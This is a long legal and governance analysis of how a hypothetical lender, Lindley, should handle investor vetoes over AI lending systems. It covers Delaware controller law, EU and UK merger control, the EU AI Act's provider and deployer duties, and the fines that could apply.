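> The directors received the full test results five days before the meeting and questioned the head of risk, the lending team and outside counsel. One director, whose bonus depends on loan volume, left before the discussion of options. The system refuses 12% of repaying borrowers in the affected districts and 4% elsewhere, and nobody can yet explain the difference. Managers expect a three-month delay to cost €6 million, but the finance team checked this figure and thinks the true cost may be lower. The board considered launching now, launching with human checks in the affected districts, and waiting. Counsel advised that the checks would leave a serious legal risk, because the fault may affect other applicants. The board voted three to one to wait. The majority believes that an unlawful fault could cost Lindley about €30 million and that waiting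 best protects its long-term value. The fourth director preferred human checks. The head of risk will report every two weeks, and the board will decide again within three months, or sooner if the testers find the cause.

These minutes help only if they are accurate. Shareholders who suspect a breach often begin by demanding board records, and emails showing that nobody read the test results would do more damage than having no minutes.

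If Lindley were a PBC whose stated benefit was fair access to credit, the minutes should also cover the effect on applicants and on that benefit. Greco and Guarnera recommend recording all three interests. PBC status could also change the decision. If the chance of an unlawful fault were only 10%, the delay would cost €6 million and save an expected €2.4 million. A PBC's board could openly accept the expected net loss of €3.6 million for the applicants' sake, or it could launch with human checks.

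| Reason the directors record | Ordinary company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting avoids a larger loss later | Protected | Protected |
| Shareholders will lose overall, but the refusals are unfair | At risk under *eBay* | Protected if informed and disinterested |
| The system is unlawful, but the fine is cheaper than waiting | Breach | Breach |

### The argument that safety controls breach duty

A shareholder could challenge the control itself, whatever the minutes contain. Directors are supposed to judge each decision on its facts, but a binding control commits them in advance. If a system narrowly misses a pass mark, or the investor refuses consent, Lindley loses the profit even if all five directors think launching is best. The directors have handed a decision about the other shareholders' money to a rule, or to someone who owes those shareholders little. Fried and Reiter argue that shareholders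 in a PBC can do very little about this in court. Giving up the profit may also achieve nothing, because less careful companies will take the business.

Companies often give up future choices in return for something they want. A borrower promises its bank not to take on more debt, and gets a lower interest rate because the promise is hard to escape. A safety control can likewise attract investment or earn a regulator's trust. Directors use their judgment when they agree to the control, and again when they decide whether to appeal, renegotiate or ask shareholders to change it. People who buy shares later can read the charter and pay less if they dislike its terms. Lindley may lose some customers to a careless competitor, but that wouldn't reduce what an unlawful lending system would cost it.

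The objection is much stronger when a majority imposes a control on existing investors without giving them anything in return. If Lindley's founders used their 52% to ban AI lending permanently because they disliked it, the lead investor would have a complaint much like eBay's. It would be far harder to attack a veto that ends when the investor's stake falls below 10%, or pass marks that the board can revise for the next review.

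## When a veto makes the investor a controller

Shareholders, unlike directors, may generally vote in their own interest. Lindley's lead investor must respect the limits in the veto clause, but otherwise it normally owes the other shareholders nothing when it refuses consent. A controlling shareholder, however, owes duties to the company and the other shareholders because it can use the company's power for its own benefit. Merger law also regulates control but defines it differently, so the same clause could make the investor a controller under EU merger law but not under Delaware corporate law.

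### Delaware's 2025 definition

Controller status matters most when a deal gives a shareholder something the others don't get. Delaware courts traditionally reviewed such deals for "entire fairness". The defendant had to prove that both the price and the process were fair, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* explains.

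Investors often could not know in advance whether they were controllers. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) describes how judges looked for "actual control" after the event and increasingly found that minority shareholders had it. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Elon Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay package, though he owned far less than half the shares. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in December 2025, but by then the legislature had changed the law.

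The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) defines a controlling stockholder in section 144 of the corporation statute. A shareholder, counted together with its affiliates and associates, must meet one of three tests:

1. It has a majority of the votes for directors generally, or for directors who together hold most of the board's votes.
2. It has the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board.
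3. It has at least one-third of the votes and the power to manage the business, which together make it as powerful as a majority shareholder.

A controller can protect a deal from challenge by getting approval from either a committee of at least two disinterested directors with power to reject the deal, or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A deal that buys out the other shareholders needs both. Without the required approval, the deal must be fair. A controller owes damages only for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality or an improper personal benefit, not for carelessness.

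The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on February 27, 2026, that these protections are constitutional and can apply retroactively, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*.

### Lindley's investor at 28% and 34%

At 28%, the investor fails all three tests. It names one director of five, or two of six after a breach, and has less than one-third of the votes. A broader veto would not change this, because below one-third the definition depends only on who chooses the board.

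Suppose the investor buys another 6% from the smaller shareholders, taking it to 34%, just over one-third. It still probably isn't a controller. Its veto over lending systems falls far short of running the business, and the founders, with 52%, can elect four directors and outvote it on everything else. The answer could change if new funding rounds cut the founders to 30% while the investor kept 34% and gained vetoes over the budget and senior hires. Bishop and colleagues, who interviewed ten leading corporate lawyers, identify holdings between one-third and one-half as the new area of dispute.

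The investor could also reach one-third without buying more shares. If Lindley bought back 16% of its shares from other holders, the investor's 28% would become exactly one-third of the remaining shares. A sister fund's shares might also count towards the investor's total.

The founders' promise to vote in support of the veto could also make the investor part of a "control group". Under the Act, shareholders who are not controllers individually can form such a group if an agreement between them gives them control together. If two founders each held 26%, a plaintiff could argue that they and the investor were a control group with 80% of the votes. A promise only to preserve the veto should not be enough to create a group, but a wider promise to vote together on directors might be.

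If the investor became a controller, most refusals would still be legally safe, because a faulty lending system hurts every shareholder in proportion to its stake. A refusal would be risky if it helped a rival lender the investor owned. The two approval routes fit that case badly, because a committee that can reject a deal with a controller has no power to reject the controller's refusal. The investor might have to prove that its refusal was fair.

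### Two doubts about the one-third line

Lawyers disagree about whether the definition applies outside section 144. The Act defines a controlling stockholder "for purposes of this section", which suggests that the old test survives in other disputes. But it also provides that nobody "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting the criteria, and that sentence would add little if it only repeated the definition. The reading that extends the definition beyond section 144 seems better, though Bishop and colleagues treated the question as open in April 2026.

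*SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) criticizes a related argument by a group of professors as "jaw-dropping". The professors contend that the new protections cover only controllers who meet the statutory definition, and that the law on other controllers is unchanged. If they are right, an investor with 28% could be worse off than one with 51%, because a court might hold that the 28% investor had duties under the old test but deny it the new protections.

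The other doubt concerns contracts. *Contract Rights and Control* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2025) points out that the definition depends on who can elect the board, although section 122(18) lets a shareholder take over the board's decisions without electing directors. The paper would treat a shareholder as a controller if its contract lets it displace the board on the decision in dispute. An investor with the right to choose Lindley's lending model would clearly qualify. A right to refuse one is harder to classify, because the investor's refusal is final but the board still decides what to propose and can keep using the old scorecard. The proposal is not the law, but a plaintiff could use it to argue against any investor whose "veto" amounts to giving instructions.

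### Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation

The LTBT seems to meet the first test, because its single share lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Whether it meets the second test is less certain, because it needs another approval to fill one of those seats. The founders' company also seems to meet the first test, with 50.1% of the general vote, so Anthropic may have two controlling stockholders.

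Controller status should rarely matter for the trust, because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and gain nothing personally if the directors they choose delay a model. It is more likely to matter for the founders, for example if Anthropic signed a contract with another business they owned.

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case. It appoints every director of the PBC, though its 26% stake would be too small to count under the third test. It also gets free staff, research and AI models from the PBC, a benefit the other shareholders don't receive. If the two signed a new agreement of this kind, the PBC would need a committee of at least two disinterested directors to approve it. Under the Act, a director is not disqualified merely because the Foundation chose them, but most of the PBC's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, which is a much closer tie. A vote of the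 other shareholders might therefore be safer.

### Joint control in EU merger law

EU merger rules apply when someone acquires control of a business, meaning the possibility of exercising decisive influence over it. Under guidance compiled by the European Commission (2021), two shareholders have joint control if each can block the decisions that determine a company's commercial strategy, since they then have to agree. Lindley's founders can already pass ordinary decisions with their 52%. If the investor could veto strategy, it would control Lindley jointly with the founders.

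Vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments or senior managers usually give an investor control. One such veto can be enough, even if the investor never uses it. Vetoes over changes to the articles, new share capital or liquidation only protect a minority investor's money and don't confer control.

Neither list includes a veto over AI, but the guidance mentions two similar rights. A veto over a company's choice of technology can point to joint control where technology is "a key feature" of the company's activities, and so can a veto over new product lines in a highly innovative market. An investor's veto over an AI developer's model releases would fit both descriptions and would almost certainly count as strategic.

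Lindley's clause is closer to the line between a protective veto and a strategic one. It looks protective because the investor has no say over the budget, can refuse only for stated reasons and cannot stop Lindley from lending with its existing scorecard. But deciding who gets a loan is the core of a lender's business, and the clause also covers software that sets prices. The investor can also refuse a system because Lindley is likely to lose money on it, which lets the investor judge the company's commercial plans. A cautious lawyer would treat the clause as strategic until someone narrowed it.

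Joint control requires a filing only if the businesses involved are large enough. Under the main EU test, at least two of them must each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU, or more than €100 million under an alternative test. Lindley's Irish subsidiary has revenue of €40 million. If the rest of the group's revenue comes from outside the EU, no EU filing is due, though national thresholds can be lower. When a filing is due, the parties must wait for approval before completing the deal, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they don't.

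If the investor's holding fell below 10% and its veto lapsed, the founders could move from joint to sole control. EU law can also treat that change as a new acquisition, for which the Commission offers a simplified procedure.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

UK law recognises a lower level of control that EU law does not. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor either actual control of a company or "material influence" over its commercial policy, provided the deal meets a revenue or market share test. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) uses vetoes to help explain the difference. An investor that can block a policy may have material influence, but it must be able to determine policy to have de facto control. A single AI veto is therefore unlikely to give an investor control in the UK, but it could still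 give the CMA power to investigate.

The CMA began looking at Microsoft in December 2023, after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft accepted, but did not control it. By then it was too late to review the original investment.

Microsoft's vetoes over OpenAI mostly gave it ordinary financial protection, and it never used an early right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Its influence came largely from its money, its exclusive supply of computing power and its rights over OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI found new investors, and in January 2025 it won more freedom to buy computing power from other suppliers.

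The CMA found that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it, since OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. The decision does not clear the partnership of competition concerns, which the CMA did not assess because it had no power to act without a change of control.

### What the FTC found

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion). It found that investors had obtained rights to be consulted and, in at least one partnership, to receive advance notice of important decisions. One person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

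At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its investor's cloud. That term has a commercial purpose, but it could hamper a safety review, because a developer that wanted to first try a risky model on a small group of its own customers might need the investor's permission.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

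### Three other rules to check

The US government can review even a small foreign stake in a company that holds sensitive personal data, such as loan applicants' finances, if the investor gains a board seat or a say in how the company uses that data. If Lindley's investor is foreign, a veto over AI lending could open the stake to review.

US antitrust law generally bars anyone from serving on the boards of two competing companies above a certain size. An investor that also backs a rival lender should name different people to the two boards, though the law can still apply if both people act as the investor's representatives.

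**Consolidated accounts.** Under international accounting rules, an investor must include a company in its group accounts if the investor has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns. A purely protective veto does not give the investor that power.

### Drafting to lower the risk

Lindley can keep most of the protection in its veto clause while giving the investor less say over strategy.

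| Term | Risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| The veto covers software that sets prices | Pricing is commercial strategy | Cover pricing only where it treats Listed Groups differently |
| The investor may refuse because of a likely loss to Lindley | The investor judges business plans | Allow refusal only for harm to applicants or a breach of law |
| The investor decides whether a system is safe | The investor can block a core activity | An outside tester decides, using published pass marks |
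| The founders promise to support the veto | A control group | Limit the promise to votes on changing or removing the veto |
| The investor may buy more shares | It reaches one-third of the votes | Remove the votes from any shares that would take it and its affiliates to one-third |
| The veto starts at signing | A missed merger or foreign-investment filing | Start the veto once any required approvals arrive |

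Replacing the investor with an outside tester helps most, but only if the tester is independent. The CMA looks at the commercial reality of an arrangement and not just its legal form, so an investor who could dismiss the tester at will would in effect still hold the veto. Lindley and the investor could agree on three testing firms in advance and rotate between them, with Lindley paying a fixed fee. The investor would sign the contract that requires the tester's approval, so that section 122(18) applies.

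Strict pass marks miss faults that nobody predicted, such as the gap between districts that Lindley's testers found. The tester should therefore be free to reject a system for serious harm that no pass mark covers, but should have to explain why in writing. The investor would no longer make the final decision in such cases. That is a small loss for an investor that mainly wants safe lending, but a large one for an investor that hoped to trade its consent for better terms.

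## Building, buying or adapting AI inside a corporate group

Lindley could buy a finished lending system, adapt a model that another company built, or have a technology company inside the group build the system. The choice affects whether an outside tester can get the access needed to judge the system, and whether Lindley learns about updates early enough for a veto to stop them. It also affects which company carries the heavier duties under the EU's AI Act.

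### Who controls the system under each choice

If Lindley buys a finished system, its Irish subsidiary will probably send each application to the vendor's servers and get back a score or a decision. The vendor can change the model at any time unless the contract forbids it. Lindley can test the system with past applications, but it can't see the training data or the model's inner workings. Lindley can stop using the system by no longer sending applications, but the vendor can also end access by retiring the product.

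Adapting a model usually means training it further on Lindley's loan records, which engineers call fine-tuning. How much control Lindley gains depends on where the model runs. If Lindley downloads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the vendor can't alter that copy, and Lindley can repeat a test on the same version a year later. If the adapted model stays on the vendor's servers, the vendor can still retire the original model, and Lindley would have to adapt and test the replacement. In both cases, Lindley knows what it added but little about the model's earlier training.

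A group technology company gives Lindley the most control in theory, because its engineers can change, inspect and switch off whatever they build. The Irish subsidiary may not share that control, since it could have no more access than an outside customer and no contract to rely on. Engineers might change a sister company's system without notice, even if they would never do that to a paying customer. If the technology company serves every lender in the group, a single mistake reaches all of them at once.

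| | Buy a finished system | Adapt a purchased model | Group company builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The vendor | Lindley, and the vendor too if it hosts the model | The technology company |
| What can Lindley inspect? | Results and the vendor's documents | Its own additions and all results | Everything except bought-in parts |
| Who can switch it off? | Lindley or the vendor | Lindley, and the vendor too if it hosts the model | The technology company, and the subsidiary if it has its own switch |
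| Does the parent's veto cover use in Ireland? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the veto stop an update? | Only if the vendor gives notice and keeps the old version running | Yes for Lindley's changes, and for the vendor's if Lindley holds the weights | Yes, if engineers report changes |

The veto covers building, buying and adapting AI because it applies to any lending system that affects an applicant at a company Lindley controls. But it binds Lindley, not the vendor, so if the vendor updates a hosted model without the investor's consent, Lindley can only stop using it.

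A fourth arrangement, in which the founders own the technology company themselves, outside the group, needs more care. The veto would still cover the use of the company's software in Ireland, but the parent could not order the company to open its files. The contract would also be a deal between Lindley and its controlling shareholders, so Lindley should get it approved by disinterested directors or shareholders.

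### Making the veto work in Ireland

The veto clause binds Lindley's parent, but the Irish subsidiary's directors have not promised the investor anything, and Irish law puts them in charge of the subsidiary's business.

Under Ireland's Companies Act 2014, shareholders can give directors binding instructions by special resolution, which takes three-quarters of the votes. They can also remove a director by a simple majority, but the standard procedure requires 28 days' notice. An AI system that decides 500 applications a week could decide 2,000 before shareholders could remove the directors who launched it.

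A faster solution is to write into the subsidiary's constitution that its directors may not put a lending system into use without the parent's written consent. Irish directors have a duty to follow their company's constitution. The rule would not necessarily cancel a contract the directors had already signed, because Irish law protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Lindley might have to pay for a system it could not use, which is a good reason to tell vendors about the rule before negotiating.

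The rule should cover changes to a system too but, as under the veto clause, switching one off should never need consent.

### Contract terms that give a buyer some control

A buyer can recover much of its lost control by contract. The terms below assume that Lindley buys a hosted system.

| Term | What Lindley should ask for | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Ten weeks' notice of any change that could alter decisions, and same-day notice of urgent security fixes | The system changes before anyone tests it |
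| Old versions | The right to stay on the approved version for six months after a new one appears | Lindley must accept the update or stop using the system |
| Audit | Access for Lindley, its outside tester and its supervisors to a test copy and to records of changes and failures | Lindley relies on the vendor's summary |
| Logs | A record of every decision and the version that made it, in Lindley's hands | Nobody can find the applicants a fault affected |
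| The vendor's suppliers | The same notice from whoever supplies the vendor's underlying model | The vendor passes on a change it didn't know about |
| Legal role | A statement that the vendor is the AI Act provider, with a list of changes Lindley may make | Lindley becomes the provider by accident |
| Exit | A year of continued service after notice, the return of Lindley's data, and no exit fee after a serious fault | Lindley keeps a bad system because leaving costs too much |

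The safety review, an appeal and the investor's answer can together take eight weeks, so ten weeks also leaves time for Lindley to answer the investor's questions.

Vendors will resist some of this. Running an old version for one customer costs money, and a vendor has good reason to quickly retire a version with a known security hole. Lindley could accept a shorter period for old versions if it kept a working fallback of its own. It should not give up the notice or the test copy, since the rest of its controls depend on them.

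An Irish subsidiary with €40 million of revenue has less bargaining power than a group with €900 million. The parent could negotiate one agreement for the whole group, but the subsidiary should sign it too. Irish law generally lets only the parties to a contract enforce it, so a subsidiary that didn't sign might have no claim if the vendor changed the model without notice.

Lindley should sign a similar contract with its own technology company. Exit terms matter less there, but notice, logs and a test copy matter just as much.

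### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. HÄRTING Rechtsanwälte's *Sind Unternehmen Anbieter oder Betreiber nach der KI-Verordnung?* (2026) explains that the role depends on the system, so a company can be the provider of one and the deployer of another. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. Employees who operate a system for their employer, such as a credit officer at Lindley, are neither.

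The Act treats consumer lending as a high-risk use of AI. Leaseurope's *When is Artificial Intelligence High Risk?* (2025) notes that the category covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The exception won't help Lindley much because, according to DLA Piper (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance limits it to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. Adding a fraud check to a lending system would therefore not take the system out of the category.

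The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. For credit systems, the provider normally does this assessment itself.

A company that deploys a high-risk AI system has fewer duties than the system's provider. Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure that the data it enters is relevant and representative, and keep logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them. Deployers must monitor the system too, a duty that financial institutions satisfy by complying with EU rules on their internal governance. Lenders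 must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

The deployer must suspend use of a system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions. A group that lets only the parent switch off the lending system could therefore force its Irish subsidiary to break the law.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for credit assessment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2, 2028 as the start date for the rules on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later.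 A three-year contract that Lindley signs today would run well past the start of the credit rules.

The Act covers systems already in use when the rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the July amendment clarified this grace period. A product now appears to qualify if one copy was lawfully in use before the rules began, so Lindley might buy an older product in 2028 and still benefit. That would be a weak reason to choose it, because the Act's preamble treats a significant change as essentially the same as a substantial modification, and few vendors will leave a lending model unchanged for years.

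### Three ways a buyer becomes the provider

A buyer can take on the provider's duties without building anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when the buyer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If Lindley buys a finished high-risk system and calls it "Lindley Decide", Lindley may be the provider because it has put its name on the system, even if only its own staff see that name. The law firm HÄRTING Rechtsanwälte warns that companies often put their own names on AI tools they offer to employees.

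Article 25 makes this rule subject to contracts that allocate the duties differently, so Lindley could ask the vendor to remain responsible. But HÄRTING Rechtsanwälte point out that a company's role depends on what it does, not on the contract alone. It is unclear whether such a contract would change which company answers to the regulator or only which one ultimately pays. A&O Shearman raise a similar question about "white label" products, which vendors sell for customers to rebrand. Lindley can avoid the problem by leaving the vendor's name on the software.

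A change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to screen job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it new kinds of data and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Retraining the software on newer applications of the same kind, or lowering the cut-off score through the vendor's settings, is much harder to classify.

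The same reasoning gives rough answers for Lindley.

| Change to a purchased lending system | Does Lindley become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Lindley raises the score that applicants need, using the vendor's settings | Probably not if the vendor's assessment covered that range; otherwise unclear |
| Lindley retrains the system each year on recent loans | Probably not if the vendor planned for it; otherwise unclear |
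| Lindley adds software that reads applicants' bank statements | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it |
| Lindley uses the system to screen job applicants as well | Very likely |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | No, but the vendor may need a new assessment |

Much therefore depends on how broad the vendor's first assessment was. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because a broad assessment takes the vendor more work at the start but saves everyone work later. Apple and Microsoft are members of Schnurr's publisher, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and both supported or contributed to the project. Companies like these would welcome a generous reading of what vendors may plan in advance, but the point about the assessment follows from the Act's own definition. Lindley should read the assessment before buying and have the contract list the planned changes.

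The legal test also differs from the limits in the investor's veto clause. Retraining that changed 1% of decisions and barely moved approval rates for each listed group would not need the investor's consent, but it might still be a substantial modification if the vendor had not planned for any retraining.

An AI system's behaviour can change when another system that supplies its inputs is updated. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk and others use that score to advise on anaesthetics and set alarms. A planned update makes the first system more accurate, but the others may work worse because they now receive different scores. Lindley would have the same problem if it bought one tool to estimate applicants' incomes and another to decide on loans. It should test the two together whenever either changes.

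Splitting a lending system into parts won't avoid the rules. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which regulators assess "split architectures" as a whole. The firm complains, with some justification, that nobody has explained where one system ends and the next begins.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by changing the system's purpose, without any technical change to the model. Suppose Lindley licenses a general-purpose chatbot, writes instructions for judging loan applications and has it rank them. This use makes the chatbot a high-risk system and Lindley its provider. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a general-purpose system to rank job applicants.

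A chatbot that only summarises files for credit officers is a harder case. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such help is close enough to the high-risk decision, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. The worry is reasonable, but a misleading summary can still change the lending decision. Until the Commission gives clearer guidance, Lindley should either keep applicants' files out of general chatbots or test the summaries as part of the lending system.

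### What the original vendor still owes

When Lindley becomes the provider, the original vendor stops being the provider of that system. Since the July amendment, Article 25 has set out in more detail what the vendor must then provide, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The amended penalties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* also add a fine for vendors that don't cooperate.

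A vendor owes none of this help, however, if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's terms ban credit decisions and Lindley uses it for them anyway, Lindley takes on all the provider's duties but has no right to the documents it needs to perform them. Lindley would probably also be in breach of its licence.

However, vendors can't rely on their terms of service alone to exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a vendor that advertises a system for almost any use as intending high-risk uses too, unless it excludes them clearly and consistently in all its materials. A ban in the terms of service would do little if a sales video showed the chatbot approving loans. In that case, the vendor might already be the provider of a high-risk system,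 and Lindley only its deployer. These guidelines are not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

A provider must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies the models, tools and services inside its high-risk system. Article 25 exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. If Lindley's technology company downloads an open model, it should therefore check whether the model's developer offers terms that meet this requirement. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, which would help smaller buyers.

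### Supply between companies in a group

The AI Act can apply to software that one group company gives another, even free of charge. Its definitions, reproduced as they now stand in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), apply to each "natural or legal person" and make no exception for groups. "Putting into service" covers both a company's own use of a system and the supply of a system to a deployer for first use.

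If Lindley's American technology company builds the system and supplies it to the Irish subsidiary under its own name, the technology company is the provider and the subsidiary is the deployer. This applies even though the technology company is outside the EU, but it must appoint a representative there. If the Irish subsidiary instead commissions the system and uses it under its own name, the subsidiary is both provider and deployer, and the technology company is its supplier.

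Both companies may use the name "Lindley", and the parent may own the trademark, so the documents should name one legal entity as the provider. This should be the company whose engineers can fix the system, because the provider must correct faults and keep the technical file up to date.

A corporate group might be tempted to make the company with the least money the provider under the EU AI Act. Hüger and Radtke (2025), in *Der Anbieter als Regelungsadressat nach der KI-Verordnung*, describe how a parent could develop a system and have a limited-liability subsidiary market it, move the development into such a subsidiary, or put the subsidiary's name on the product. The Act identifies providers mainly by formal facts such as whose name is on the system, so the rule is easy to apply but also easy to get around. Hüger and Radtke considered whether courts could instead look to whoever really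 developed the system, but found no convincing legal basis for it.

Making a shell company the provider may still fail to protect the parent. The parent can be liable on other grounds under data protection law and ordinary liability law, and regulators may calculate fines from the whole group's revenue. The shell company would also struggle to perform a provider's duties, because it would employ nobody who understood the model.

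Apollo Research notes that the Act does not obviously cover models that a developer uses only internally, but offers four readings under which it might, one of which relies on the words "own use". This uncertainty matters less for a lender such as Lindley, because its lending system would affect applicants in Ireland from the first day.

### Adapting a general-purpose model

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These providers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and give information to companies that build on the models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as major accidents.

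Adapting a general-purpose AI model rarely makes a company its provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a rough test for this, which is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

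Lindley would fall far below that threshold. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 loan files of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), and goes through the files three times. That makes 600 million tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of that is 2 × 10²⁴, or about 8,000 times as many as Lindley would use.

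Lindley would still be the provider of the lending system it made from the model. It is easy to confuse being the provider of a system with being the provider of a model, and a vendor's assurance that "fine-tuning does not make you a provider" may be true only of the model.

### How large could a fine be?

The maximum fine for a provider or deployer that breaches its duties is €15 million or, if the offender is an "undertaking", 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lindley's maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts.

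| Whose turnover counts | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group's €900 million | €27 million | €27 million |
| The Irish subsidiary's €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million |
| €40 million, if the subsidiary were an independent small company | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

The last row differs because the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. Since July, the same rule has applied to somewhat larger companies that the EU calls small mid-caps. The Irish subsidiary can't use this rule because the EU's definitions of both categories include a controlling parent's staff and finances, and Lindley's group is far too big. Belonging to the group therefore raises the subsidiary's maximum from €1.2 million to at least €15 million, even if a court counts only the subsidiary's own turnover.

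The AI Act doesn't define "undertaking", so it is not settled whether group turnover counts. In EU competition law, the word means an economic unit, which can include a parent and its subsidiaries. The EU's Court of Justice applied that meaning to the maximum fines under data protection law in February 2025. Hüger and Radtke think a similarly broad reading of the AI Act could include the group, but are waiting to see what authorities and courts do.

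Lindley should assume that its maximum is €27 million. There is an argument for the narrow reading, because the preamble to the data protection law refers expressly to competition law and the AI Act has no matching passage. But the two laws use nearly the same formula for the same purpose, and the narrow reading would reward the shell companies that Hüger and Radtke describe.

The actual fine could be much lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the company was negligent and whether it reported the problem itself. A lender that found a fault in its weekly tests and switched the system off that day would have a much stronger case for a lower fine than one that learned of the fault from a press report.

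The Commission, not national authorities, fines providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3% or €15 million, but refers to the provider's own turnover and doesn't use the word "undertaking". A small developer inside a large group could therefore argue that only its own revenue counts, though a court might reject that distinction as too technical.

### California and New York count affiliates

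California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids this argument by expressly counting affiliates. Its strictest duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue would exceed the threshold if its parent had $490 million, but the revenue of an investor without control would not count.

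The law covers only "frontier" developers, meaning those that have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Developers above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature rewrote it in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the $500 million revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

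Lindley meets the revenue test in both laws but is not a frontier developer. Its fine-tuning used about 1/400,000 of the threshold amount of computing power, and buying a model from a frontier developer doesn't make the buyer one.

### Outsourcing does not transfer responsibility

Financial supervisors have dealt with outsourcing for much longer than with AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes banks and many other financial firms "fully responsible" for meeting their legal obligations when they buy technology services. It also requires their contracts for important services to include rights of access, inspection and audit, and a way to leave. American banking agencies took the same view of responsibility in their 2023 joint guidance.

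The EU law does not cover some non-bank lenders. But the Central Bank of Ireland's 2021 outsourcing guidance applies to all the firms it regulates, and the Central Bank expects them to manage outsourcing to their own group as carefully as outsourcing to outside companies. The Irish directors can't approve a system simply because head office built it. They need to see the test results and be free to reject the system.

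These rules also help Lindley negotiate. A vendor that refuses audit rights to one small lender may grant them when it learns that most financial customers need the same clause.

### Does buying lower Lindley's exposure?

A buyer that remains a deployer has fewer duties under the AI Act and doesn't have to produce the technical file or the conformity assessment. For a subsidiary with €40 million of revenue, that saving is considerable. Vendors can also spread the cost of testing over many customers, so a good vendor may make a safer system than Lindley could.

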